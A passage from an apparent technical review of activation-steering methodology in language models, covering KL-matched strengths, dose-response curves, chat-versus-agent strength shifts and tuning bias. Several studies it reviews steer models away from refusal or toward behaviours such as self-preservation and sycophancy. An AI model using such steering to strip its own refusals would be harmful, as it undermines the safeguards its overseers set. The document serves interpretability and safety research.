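The choice of rule affects a second result. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% better than Δμ at equal KL. In Llama, the direction at 100τ had 1.29 times the effect of Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker's linear model, which multiplies the vector's length relative to Δμ by its cosine with Δμ, predicted 1.12. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the vector must have been at least 1.12 times as long as Δμ. At equal norms, its advantage would shrink from 29% to at most about 15%, again assuming that effect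 is proportional to length. The advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

### What a KL budget depends on

Papers can match interventions by KL and still use very different strengths. Luo and colleagues set a budget of about 0.1 nats over 16 tokens, while Sadeghi and Becker used about 0.002 nats at a single token. If the 0.1 is an average per token, it is 50 times the other budget and would require about seven times the strength for the same vector. If it is a total over the 16 tokens, the strengths would differ by less than a factor of two. A reader can't convert one budget into the other without knowing how many tokens the researchers measured and whether they added or averaged the KL across them.

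The choice of reference prompts can matter even more, because a vector may hardly affect neutral text but strongly affect the task. Sadeghi and Becker encountered this problem when they steered by rotation, using a gate that reduced the rotation for some activations. For one sentiment direction in Llama, the gate's average value was 0.03 on neutral sentences and 0.32 on the task, so matching the KL on neutral text allowed a much stronger intervention on the task than the budget indicated.

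With this method, an intermediate direction steered Llama's truthfulness 1.73 times as strongly as Δμ, although it had shown no advantage with ordinary addition. Sadeghi and Becker warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the gate favoured the intermediate directions.

Measuring KL on the task prompts would avoid this mismatch, but it would also count the intended change as disturbance. A vector that changes the answer would use more of its KL budget than one that fails. This is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues, who compare two patches that are supposed to do the same thing. They still describe their method as a diagnostic, since it needs the model's output on the input under evaluation and so can't be used by someone who has to fix the strength in advance.

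KL also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Raising a word's probability from 0.01% to 1% gives a KL of about 0.01 nats if the other words' probabilities shrink in proportion. Shifting a choice between two words from 50–50 to 57–43 gives about the same KL. If the unlikely word begins a dangerous instruction, few people would consider the two changes equally serious.

### When equal disturbance is the wrong control

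Some experiments measure how sensitive a model is to a change. Billa, for example, measured how much the logits respond to a vector of fixed length at different layers. Adjusting the length at each layer so that the output changed by the same amount would remove the difference the experiment is meant to find. The same applies when comparing how strongly different models react to a given relative change.

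Comparing vectors at equal disturbance to the output can also be biased against those with a broad purpose. A vector that makes a model write in French has to change nearly every word, including on neutral prompts, while a vector for weddings needs to change only a few. If both are limited to the same small KL divergence, the French vector might fail to switch the language at all, even if the model represents French as clearly as weddings.

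In other experiments, the vector's length is part of what is being tested. For example, Zhou's fear vector should keep its natural length if the aim is to test a shift of exactly that size, regardless of the resulting KL divergence.

KL matching can require very long vectors in directions that have little effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues first let their patches grow to at most twice their original length. When they raised the limit to four times, they found a match in 139 of the 203 searches that had failed, typically at 2.3 to 3 times the original length. They caution that such patches may push activations outside their usual range. Random vectors in a steering experiment could do the same. If a random vector has to be ten times as long as the steering vector to produce the same KL, a poor result may only show that the activation no longer resembles anything the model normally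 produces.

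## What does a result at a single steering strength leave out?

Researchers can match interventions by norm or by KL divergence, but a comparison at one matched strength still gives only one point on each vector's dose-response curve. The term comes from pharmacology and means a plot of a drug's effect against its dose. As steering gets stronger, its effect usually grows slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off or reverses, while the text deteriorates and eventually stops making sense.

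A result at a single steering strength can't separate potency, which is how much steering it takes to get an effect, from efficacy, which is the largest effect that steering can achieve. If one vector has twice the effect of another at a strength of 2, it may have a larger maximum effect, or it may only reach the same maximum at a lower strength.

### Why a word can become likelier and then less likely

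Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the shape of the curve for a simplified language model. Its concepts are sets of words that don't overlap, and each prompt contains words from only one concept. A word has one probability after prompts about its own concept and a lower one after all other prompts. The model assigns each prompt a freely trainable vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has no normalisation and no layers after the point of steering, and it reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly.

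The steering vector is the average vector of prompts about the target concept minus the average of other prompts. Adding α times this vector changes the probability p(z) of a word z to

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where M(z) is the word's average log-probability after the target prompts minus its average after the others. M is positive for words in the target concept and zero or negative for the rest.

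Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d log p_α(z)/dα = M(z) − average M

where the average weights each word by its current probability. A word therefore gains probability as long as its M is above average. But steering keeps raising the average, because it moves probability toward words with a higher M. Most words eventually fall below the average and start to lose probability again, while those with the highest M keep rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this pattern a "bump", and prove that words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it.

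Suppose a researcher steers toward joy. After some prompt, "happy" has a probability of 5% and an M of 1, "ecstatic" has 0.1% and an M of 2, and all other words together have 94.9% and an M of −1.

| Strength α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 27.6% | 1.5% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 9.9% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 27.7% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 47.7% | 52.0% | 99.7% |
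| 6 | 11.0% | 89.0% | 100.0% |

A researcher who scored only "happy" would find steering very effective at a strength of 3 and rather weak at 6, while one who counted both words would see the concept keep getting stronger as the steering strength increased.

The total probability of the target concept always rises in this model, along an S-shaped curve whose position depends on the prompt. The formula is simple if all target words share one value of M and all other words share another. With a starting probability of p₀, the concept reaches 50% at

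α₅₀ = log((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (M_target − M_other)

If the two values of M differ by 2, a prompt that starts at 5% needs a strength of about 1.5 to reach 50%, and a prompt that starts at 1% needs about 2.3. At a strength of 2, the concept's probability would be 74% after the first prompt and 36% after the second, although both curves end at 100%.

### Damage to the text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage by the increase in cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For small α,

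increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½α² · (variance of M, averaged over prompts)

The simplified model fits its data exactly, so this increase equals the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered models and therefore follows the same quadratic law.

The formula has no linear term, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This conclusion assumes a perfect fit, since a model that is already as good as possible can only get worse. Real models can still improve, at least on particular tasks. For instance, the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained more than doubled the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

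A separate result covers very large strengths and applies to transformers with normalisation. As α grows, the steering vector becomes much longer than everything else in the residual stream, because normalisation limits how much the later layers can add. The logits then approach

LN(±v)Wᵀ

where LN is the final normalisation, W is the output matrix, and the sign is that of α. The prompt no longer has any influence on the output. The damage therefore levels off too, and steering even harder changes almost nothing. Nothing guarantees that the target concept is at its most likely in this limit, since the final probabilities depend only on which tokens the vector happens to favour.

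### How real models compare with the theory

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and on twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. The predictions about damage were the best supported. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero steering strength in every model and levelled off at high strengths.

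Individual tokens also showed the predicted bumps, but the plots include only the eight tokens that were most likely at a very high steering strength, so they can't show how common bumps are across the whole vocabulary. At early layers, the tokens that came to dominate often had little to do with the concept.

The prediction of an S-shaped concept curve was less reliable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call it "more often true than false". For each strength, they sampled 384 completions and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. They traced the early rise in one of these curves, for Gemma 3 1B steered toward evil, to words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed most of that rise, so part of the curve's odd shape came from the scoring.

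The original judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so its scores can stay high at strengths well above the point where the text becomes useless. Other scores fall at high strengths, as in the inverted-U curve that Wu, Zhao and Chen found in their 17-model audit.

A result for the target behaviour at one steering strength does not show how much the steering damaged the model's general performance. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (November 2024) warned that many steering papers either did not measure this damage or used measures that understated it. It recommended testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring their perplexity on high-quality text.

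### The same model as amplifier and attenuator

Researchers mostly calibrate steering on single chat questions, but many deployed models work as agents that call tools over several turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, studied whether a strength chosen in chat still means the same thing there. The first version of the paper, from July, summarised each model by a ratio measured at one strength:

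T = effect in the agent setting / effect in the chat setting

Pinto's earlier version classified models with a ratio above 1 as amplifiers and those with a ratio below 1 as attenuators. Pinto later replaced it with a version that tests a range of strengths in both settings and rejects that classification.

The vectors steered models toward or away from refusing requests. Both settings used the same 200 requests, word for word, but the agent prompt added tool descriptions and formatting rules that made it three to five times as long. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so whether a model counted as an amplifier depended on the strength tested. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.84 to 10.05 in Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal.

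Different starting points can produce such a range. Suppose a model without steering refuses 10% of requests in chat and 25% as an agent. Weak steering raises these rates to 12% and 45%, gains of 2 and 20 percentage points, so the ratio of the agent gain to the chat gain is 10. Strong steering raises both rates to 95%, gains of 85 and 70 points, so the ratio is 0.82. The model responds to weaker steering as an agent, but its refusal rate has less room to rise, and a single ratio can't show both.

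The ratio can also hide a real difference between models. Llama had a ratio of 1.00 at a strength of 9, and Qwen2.5-7B had a ratio of 1.04 at a strength of 53, with overlapping confidence intervals. Yet Llama needed more steering as an agent than in chat, while Qwen needed less. Both strengths were well past the steep part of the curve, where steering has similar effects in the two settings regardless of which responds sooner. Pinto found nine such overlaps among 80 possible pairs, so they are not typical.

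### Measuring the shift in strength

Pinto proposes comparing the strengths that produce half of the maximum effect. Pharmacologists call this dose the EC50. To estimate it, Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers (a floor, a ceiling, a steepness and a midpoint m) in each setting, and then took the difference:

dEC50 = m_agent − m_chat

A negative value means that the model needs less steering as an agent. The difference is in the model's own units of strength, so Pinto also reports a logarithmic version:

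Λ = log m_agent − log m_chat = log(m_agent/m_chat)

If another researcher used a unit ten times smaller, both midpoints and the difference dEC50 would be ten times larger, but Λ would stay the same.

| Model and direction | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | dEC50 | Λ | Agent midpoint as share of chat midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, toward refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 | +0.19 | 121% |
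| Qwen2.5-3B, toward refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 | −0.01 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B, away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 | −0.37 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 | −1.01 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, toward refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 | −0.47 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B, toward refusal | 2,319.8 | 1,433.7 | −886.1 | −0.48 | 62% |

When Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B were steered in the same direction, both needed a little over 60% of their chat strength, and their values of Λ are almost identical. But Gemma's dEC50 is about 72 times as large, which makes it look far more sensitive to the change of setting. This raw difference can mislead even within one model. Qwen2.5-7B has the larger dEC50 when steered toward refusal, but the larger relative shift when steered away from it.

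Residual-relative units would not have solved the problem. Dividing each chat midpoint by the model's residual norm reduced the spread between models from 479-fold to 22-fold, and Gemma accounted for most of the remaining spread. Lim and colleagues had the same trouble with Gemma 3 when they normalised their coefficients. Λ avoids this problem by comparing each model only with itself.

A change in the residual norm doesn't explain the shifts either. In the five cases where Pinto compared the norms, the norm was 9% to 14% smaller in the agent setting, so the same coefficient made a larger relative change. That should lower the agent midpoint by about the same percentage in every model. In Llama the midpoint rose instead, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell by much more.

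### How far to trust the midpoints

A midpoint can be badly wrong if the model stops producing coherent outputs within the range of strengths tested. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B, acting as an agent, toward refusal at a strength of 30, almost all of its coherent outputs were refusals, but only 23% of outputs were still coherent. At 43, only two of 200 outputs were coherent and the measured effect had dropped to zero. The fitted curve therefore sloped downward, with a midpoint of 37.1 and a shift in midpoint (dEC50) of +20.4. Using the strength at which the measured effects crossed one half as the midpoint gave a shift of −3.6 instead. Pinto excluded this case, although it would have been the largest positive shift in the study.

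Without it, Llama is the only model that clearly needed more steering as an agent, and even that result depends on which strengths are included. For each case, Pinto set a limit on strength, above which the steering vector separated the two settings no better than random vectors did. When Pinto dropped the strengths above this limit, Llama's shift was still positive, but its confidence interval of −0.03 to 1.59 included zero. The evidence that models can shift in opposite directions is therefore fairly weak. The evidence that the agent setting can lower the strength required is better, because it clearly did so in three models.

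The cause of the shift is also uncertain. The chat prompt included an instruction to comply with requests, and the agent prompt did not, so some of the shift may have nothing to do with tools or formatting. Pinto planned an experiment that would edit the agent format while keeping the task information fixed, but did not run it because a preliminary test could not reliably measure the effects of the edits.

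The half-maximal strength itself reduces a curve to a single number. In three of five cases, the shift at a quarter of the maximum effect differed from the shift at three-quarters, so the agent curve was not just the chat curve moved sideways. Estimates of dEC50 also varied by up to a factor of three depending on the type of curve Pinto fitted, though the direction of the shift was much more stable than its size.

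Several of Pinto's predictions failed. A measure based on a model's response to small amounts of steering had put the shifts of the first four models, and then five, in the correct order. Before running the test on Gemma, Pinto used this measure to predict that its shift would be positive and the largest of six after normalisation, but the shift was clearly negative. For now, someone who wants to know the right strength for an agent has to measure the curve in that setting.

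Once the range of strengths was wide enough, the ratio could be computed in every case, so Pinto could not test the other hope, that midpoints would be available for models in which a ceiling or floor makes the ratio impossible to compute. Existing data rarely have that range. Of the 25 sets of strengths that Pinto had tested in both settings for the first version, only one had at least five strengths, spanned a factor of four and bracketed the midpoint.

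### One vector for four tasks

Changing a steering vector's strength can change which behaviour it produces. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note from November, Hewitt (2026) describes using gradient descent to train one vector that steers a language model for four different tasks, one of which is to write with negative sentiment. Each task has its own norm, and at that norm the vector steers for that task alone. This vector doesn't fit the assumption behind a dose-response curve for one behaviour, which is that more strength gives more of the same behaviour until the text breaks down.

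In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for a different task. Their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah of Anthropic added in 2024 that the length along a direction represents how intense a feature is, or how confident the model is that the feature is present. Length does not always work this way, since Hewitt's four-task vector produces a different task at each of four norms. A researcher who tested it at only one of those norms would have named it after one task and had no reason to suspect the other three.

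Hewitt takes the experiments as evidence that models process directions in a highly non-linear way, but the four-task result may not require such non-linearity. In the joy example above, "ecstatic" replaces "happy" as the strength rises, even though every logit changes linearly. If the two words had belonged to different tasks, the vector would have switched from one task to the other. It is unclear whether a similar effect can explain whole responses on four tasks, but the switch makes a test at one strength equally unreliable under either explanation.

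It's less clear how much this matters for ordinary steering vectors, such as the difference between two averages. Hewitt's vector was found through training, probably from among many candidates. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) found that adding perpendicular components to a steering vector often made almost no difference to how well it worked. If many vectors produce negative sentiment at one norm, training can select one that does something else at three others. A vector computed from averages hasn't gone through this selection.

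Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations are odd too. Trained vectors also tend to steer better and with fewer side effects. This is a good reason not to dismiss them as artificial, but it isn't evidence of how often an ordinary vector's function changes with strength. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear.

The curves from Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that increasing the strength of a vector computed from averages usually makes the target concept more common, at least over some range. But their vector for evil made Gemma 3 1B write about cold and sadness before it wrote about cruelty, which is a milder version of the same problem. To learn how common this is, researchers would have to score several behaviours at every strength, because a curve for one behaviour can't show what came before it or replaced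 it.

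## How does tuning the layer and strength change which method wins?

In most steering papers, researchers search for one point on the dose-response curve and report only that point. The reported number therefore depends on the method, the score they maximised, the settings they tried and the examples they used to compare those settings. If these choices differ, two careful papers can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

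### The objective of the search

Suppose researchers test methods A and B at three strengths. At each strength, they measure how many percentage points the method adds to the target behaviour and how many it subtracts from the score on a test of general ability. The numbers are invented.

| Strength | A: gain in behaviour | A: loss of ability | B: gain in behaviour | B: loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
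| 1 | 12 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 3 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 32 | 8 |

If only the target behaviour counts, A wins by 45 to 32. If the researchers allow a loss of at most 3 points, A has to stay at strength 1 and B wins by 28 to 12. With a limit of 5 points, A wins again, by 36 to 28. The result also depends on which strengths the researchers test. If A would gain 31 points and lose 3 at a strength of 1.8, testing that strength would make A the winner under the 3-point limit too.

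AxBench, the steering benchmark from 2025, builds the trade-off into the score. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate every steered response from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the ratings is zero. A response that expresses the concept fully but gets only 1 for relevance and fluency scores 1.2, while one that expresses the concept only partly but gets 2 for relevance and fluency scores 1.5. The search therefore tends to select moderate strengths.

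A method can do well on this score and still cause side effects that the score doesn't measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Some recent steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. But when the paper plotted concept expression against the average of eleven side effects, such as losses in mathematics and changes in social bias, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. The recent methods' lead on AxBench therefore depends partly on which side effects the score includes. Prompting still isn't the best choice for every purpose, since some steering methods reach a level of concept expression that it doesn't.

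### Choosing and scoring on the same examples

Every measured score depends partly on luck. If researchers test many settings and report the highest score, they tend to pick a lucky one, so the reported score is too high on average.

Suppose K settings all have the same true accuracy p, and the researchers measure each on n questions. The random error of one measurement has a standard deviation of

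s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If all settings have the same true accuracy and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 5 scores exceeds that accuracy by about 1.16 standard errors, and the best of 110 by about 2.5. With a true accuracy of 70% and 50 questions, the standard error is 6.5 points, so the best of 5 settings looks about 7.5 points better than it is, and the best of 110 about 16 points better. With 1,500 questions, the best of 110 looks only about 3 points better. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring layers behave alike and all settings are tested on the same questions, so the actual bias is usually smaller.

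This bias can also change a ranking, because it raises scores more for methods with more settings to try. A method that adds a vector has a layer and a strength to tune, while a method that removes a direction completely may have only a layer.

The usual remedy is to choose the setting on one set of examples and score it on another. For each concept in AxBench, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions, chose the strength on five and scored it on the other five. This removes the bonus from tuning and scoring on the same examples, but with only five instructions to tune on, the search will often miss the best strength. Missing it can greatly lower the score of a method that works only over a narrow range of strengths, but matters little for one that works over a wide range. Averaging over 500 concepts makes the final scores precise but doesn't correct the poorly chosen strengths.

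For some tests, Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method using the same instructions they used for evaluation. They acknowledge that this may somewhat inflate the results. The effect is probably small, because using a single strength for all concepts leaves little room to overfit to individual prompts.

### Five methods, one grid

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) applied the same search to five methods on three models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). DIM and ACE remove a direction from the activations. DIM sets the component along that direction to zero, and ACE sets that component to its average on a set of contrasting examples. CAA, PCA and LAT add a direction. CAA adds the difference between two averages, PCA adds the main direction in which activations vary, and LAT adds a similar direction at several layers.

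Siu and colleagues searched every second layer between about 25% and 80% of the model's depth. For the three additive methods, they also tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded any setting that changed the next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. From the rest, they chose the setting that scored best on validation data, a tenth of each dataset, and reported results on a separate half.

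They also ran the search without the KL limit. The table gives Llama's validation scores for reducing answers that contradict a supplied text.

| Method | With the KL limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.493 | 0.655 |
| CAA | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| DIM | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| ACE | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| LAT | 0.433 | 0.647 |

LAT moves from last place to second when the limit is removed. The search maximised these scores on only 94 prompts, so they include some luck, but a jump of 0.21 is probably too large for luck to explain. The limit also left DIM with no result for suppressing refusal in Gemma, because none of its settings stayed within the limit.

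Siu and colleagues measured each method's effectiveness as the share of the gap between the unsteered score and a perfect score that steering closes. They also measured its "entanglement", the typical size of the unintended changes on all the other datasets. The table shows the method with the highest ratio of effectiveness to entanglement in each case.

| Aim | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
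|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusal | ACE, 5.96 | ACE, 7.91 | ACE, 9.68 |
| Reduce hallucination | CAA, 0.04 | PCA, 1.76 | ACE, 1.20 |
| Reduce bias | LAT, 7.05 | DIM, 5.61 | LAT, 8.37 |

Ranking methods by the ratio of effect to entanglement can favor a method that has little effect, if its entanglement is small enough. LAT had the best ratio for bias in two models, although its absolute effect there was small. A method that closes 7% of the gap with an entanglement of 1% gets the same ratio as one that closes 70% with an entanglement of 10%, though most users would prefer one to the other.

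The shared grid may also have been less fair than it looks. Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1, so the additive methods could add at most 3 raw units at a layer. Based on the residual norms that Lim and colleagues measured, 3 units is about 37% of the typical norm in Llama 3.1 8B but only 4% in Qwen2.5 7B. Lim and colleagues settled on 37.4 units for their own steering task in the Qwen model, about 12 times the grid's maximum.

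The selected settings fit this explanation. Siu and colleagues list nine choices per model for the additive methods, covering explicit bias and two kinds of hallucination. With the KL limit in place, the search chose the largest available strength for six of the nine in Gemma, five in Qwen and two in Llama. Dropping the limit changed none of the nine choices in Gemma, two in Qwen and six in Llama. In Gemma and Qwen, the grid seems to have mostly ended before steering became strong enough to reach the KL limit. ACE and DIM may therefore lead on refusal in Qwen partly because the grid was too narrow for their competitors.

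Siu and colleagues found little agreement between methods on the best layer or strength. When they tried to reduce invented facts in Llama, the selected layer ranged from 8 to 24 across the five methods. Some of this disagreement means little, because the choice of layer is nearly arbitrary when validation scores are close. In Qwen, the selected layers for the same task ranged from 13 to 21, but the validation scores were all between 13.0% and 14.5% on 200 questions, a difference of three questions.

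### How much loss of ability to allow

In November 2026, Raj directly tested how the result depends on how much ability a model is allowed to lose. Raj applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The tests covered seven behaviours: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems.

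Raj first chose a layer based only on its effect on behaviour. Raj steered at every layer with strengths of −1 and 1, then tested the nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2 and chose the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.

Raj considered ability only after choosing the layer, when selecting the strength. Raj picked the strength with the largest gain in behaviour among those that kept accuracy losses within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (plausible continuations of everyday events). A strength passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the limit on all three.

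Finally, Raj froze each setting and tested it on new questions. Raj kept a setting if its effect on behaviour was still clearly positive and it passed all three benchmarks again. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 combinations.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with any steering | Survived | Survival rate | Survivors as a share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
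| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, the search chose a strength of zero in 32 of the 56 combinations. The survival rate leaves out those combinations, so it makes the limit look less restrictive than it was.

Across the 109 different settings that the search selected, the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on new questions, so selection bias had a negligible effect on the measured change in behaviour. Ability held up less well. Of the 24 settings chosen under the 1-point limit, 23 still changed behaviour as intended, but only nine passed the benchmarks again.

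The other 15 may not have damaged the model. Suppose steering changes 5% of a model's answers, with as many changing for the better as for the worse. On 1,500 questions, the lower end of the confidence interval would be about one point below the measured change. A harmless setting would then pass a 1-point limit about half the time on each benchmark, and perhaps one time in eight on all three, but it would almost always pass a 3-point limit. Raj also warns that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds.

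In the two-step search, a layer with a slightly smaller effect on behaviour but much less damage never reaches the second step. Choosing the layer and strength together under the loss limit might therefore find more usable interventions.

The result also depends on which abilities the limit protects. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that wasn't among the protected benchmarks. This average is rough because Raj used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Still, a search that protected mathematics would probably have chosen weaker steering in some cases.

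Multiple-choice questions also turned out to be a poor guide to free text for some behaviours. A language model rated written answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, with these averages:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

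Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. A search that scored free text might have picked different layers and strengths for the other two.

### Tuned vectors against untuned controls

At each of the 109 settings, Raj compared the steering vectors with 20 control directions of each of three kinds: random directions of the same length, directions from the same examples with labels swapped at random, and random directions scaled to produce the same KL divergence on prompts about the other behaviours.

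The controls had average effects close to zero, but that alone is weak evidence, because random directions are as likely to push a behaviour down as up and their effects cancel out in the average. Comparing the steering vector with the strongest controls is more informative. It beat the 97.5th percentile of the random directions of equal length at 96% of settings, of the KL-matched directions at 84%, and of the label-swapped directions at 73%. Luo and colleagues also found label-swapped vectors the hardest to beat.

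All the controls used a layer and strength chosen for the steering vector. This is the right way to test whether the direction matters at that setting, but it doesn't show how well the best random direction would do if its own layer and strength were tuned. Still, the average gain of 0.124 on new questions makes it unlikely that a typical random direction would match the steering vector.

### Preferring the weakest setting that works

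Lim and colleagues used a different rule to choose the layer and strength for the vector that makes models say a question can't be answered. They first tested the three difference vectors they had built it from, at a range of middle layers and four strengths. A setting was eligible if at most 10% of its outputs were invalid, and they chose the layer where an eligible strength had the largest average effect. They then tested the final vector at that layer with seven strengths and chose the smallest eligible strength that reached 95% of the largest effect.

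These two rules can select very different strengths on the flat part of a curve. If a strength of 0.5 has an effect of 95% and a strength of 1 has an effect of 98%, Raj's rule selects 1 (if ability stays within the limit) and Lim and colleagues' rule selects 0.5. The two results would look almost the same in a table of effects, even though the intervention at 0.5 is half as large.

A 10% cap on invalid outputs is also a very different limit from Raj's. Lim and colleagues counted an output as invalid if it was almost empty, highly repetitive, or mostly characters other than letters and spaces. Human raters agreed with the check on 86 of 100 outputs it flagged and found only one bad output among 100 it passed. The check therefore catches broken text reliably but doesn't catch fluent wrong answers.

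The second-stage grid covered strengths from 0.2 to 1.1 times the typical residual norm in four models but only 0.01 to 0.1 in Gemma 3, so it excluded the final strength of 0.65 used for three of the other models. A wider grid would probably not have changed Gemma's result much, because the first stage tested strengths up to 0.3 and only low ones kept the text valid.

### A cheaper search can pick a different winner

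Full searches are expensive, so Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a way to choose the layer before steering at all. They projected the training examples onto the steering vector and calculated how well the two classes separate:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

Here + and − stand for the examples with and without the behaviour. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs. Testing only the layer with the highest d′ took five runs, and testing the top three took 15.

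The test covered five behaviours in three models. In multiple-choice tests, the top layer recovered a median of 83% of the improvement from the full search, and the best of the top three recovered 97%. In free text, the results depended on which activations the vector was built from. The top layer recovered a median of 89% with activations averaged over the whole response, 80% with the last token of the prompt, and only 33% with the last token of the response. For the same three vectors, in that order, the top three layers recovered 100%, 99% and 90%.

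Hundia and colleagues considered a strength only if at least 29 of 32 responses at that strength were reasonably fluent, so that broken text would not count as success.

The smaller search takes 22 times less compute and has a median of 80% or 89%, but some methods lose more from it than others. In the two cases below, the kind of vector that wins depends on the size of the search. Scores run from 0 to 1.

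| Model and behaviour | Averaged over the response: top layer only | Same, full search | Last prompt token: top layer only | Same, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, hallucination | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate rewards | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Each behaviour had only 32 test prompts, so these reversals are suggestive at best. Unsteered scores for the same model and behaviour differed by up to 0.09 between sets of runs, which is as large as the gaps in the Gemma row.

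### Separate tuning or one setting for all?

Tuning each method separately shows how well it can do with a given amount of search, which is usually what someone who wants to use steering needs to know. It is also fair to methods that work best at different layers or whose strength is measured in different units. But the comparison is fair only if the grid covers the useful range of every method, which the SteeringSafety grid may not have done. A method with few settings also shouldn't be compared with one that has hundreds on the same data used to choose the settings.

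Using the same layer and strength for all methods shows what happens when only the direction changes. This suits a control experiment, or a test of whether two vectors of the same size have different effects. For example, Lim and colleagues applied a separate refusal vector at the layer and strength they had chosen for their own vector, to see whether the model declined in different words. Using this design to compare how well the two vectors work would be unfair, because they had tuned the layer and strength for only one of them.

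A fixed setting can also favour a method unintentionally. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both Gemma models, partly because the developers of three of the trained methods had used that layer. This may have given those three methods an advantage. A bad fixed setting can also make steering itself look ineffective, as it did for some of the larger models in the 17-model audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen.

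Between these extremes, researchers can tune one strength per method and use it for every concept, as Yang and colleagues did in their tests of other languages and smaller training sets. AxBench allows a different strength for each concept, which helps methods whose best strength varies a lot between concepts. Someone who has to use a single strength throughout will get results closer to Yang and colleagues'.

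## How do the corrupted input and the scoring metric change a patching result?

Researchers must choose a corrupted input and a scoring metric for patching, though they have no coefficient to tune. Either choice can change which parts of a model seem to matter, and sometimes whether a part seems to help or hurt.

### From three runs to one score

Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of a model supplies "Paris" after the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and copies activations from it into a run on the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this example and compare the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in the clean, corrupted and patched runs:

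score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

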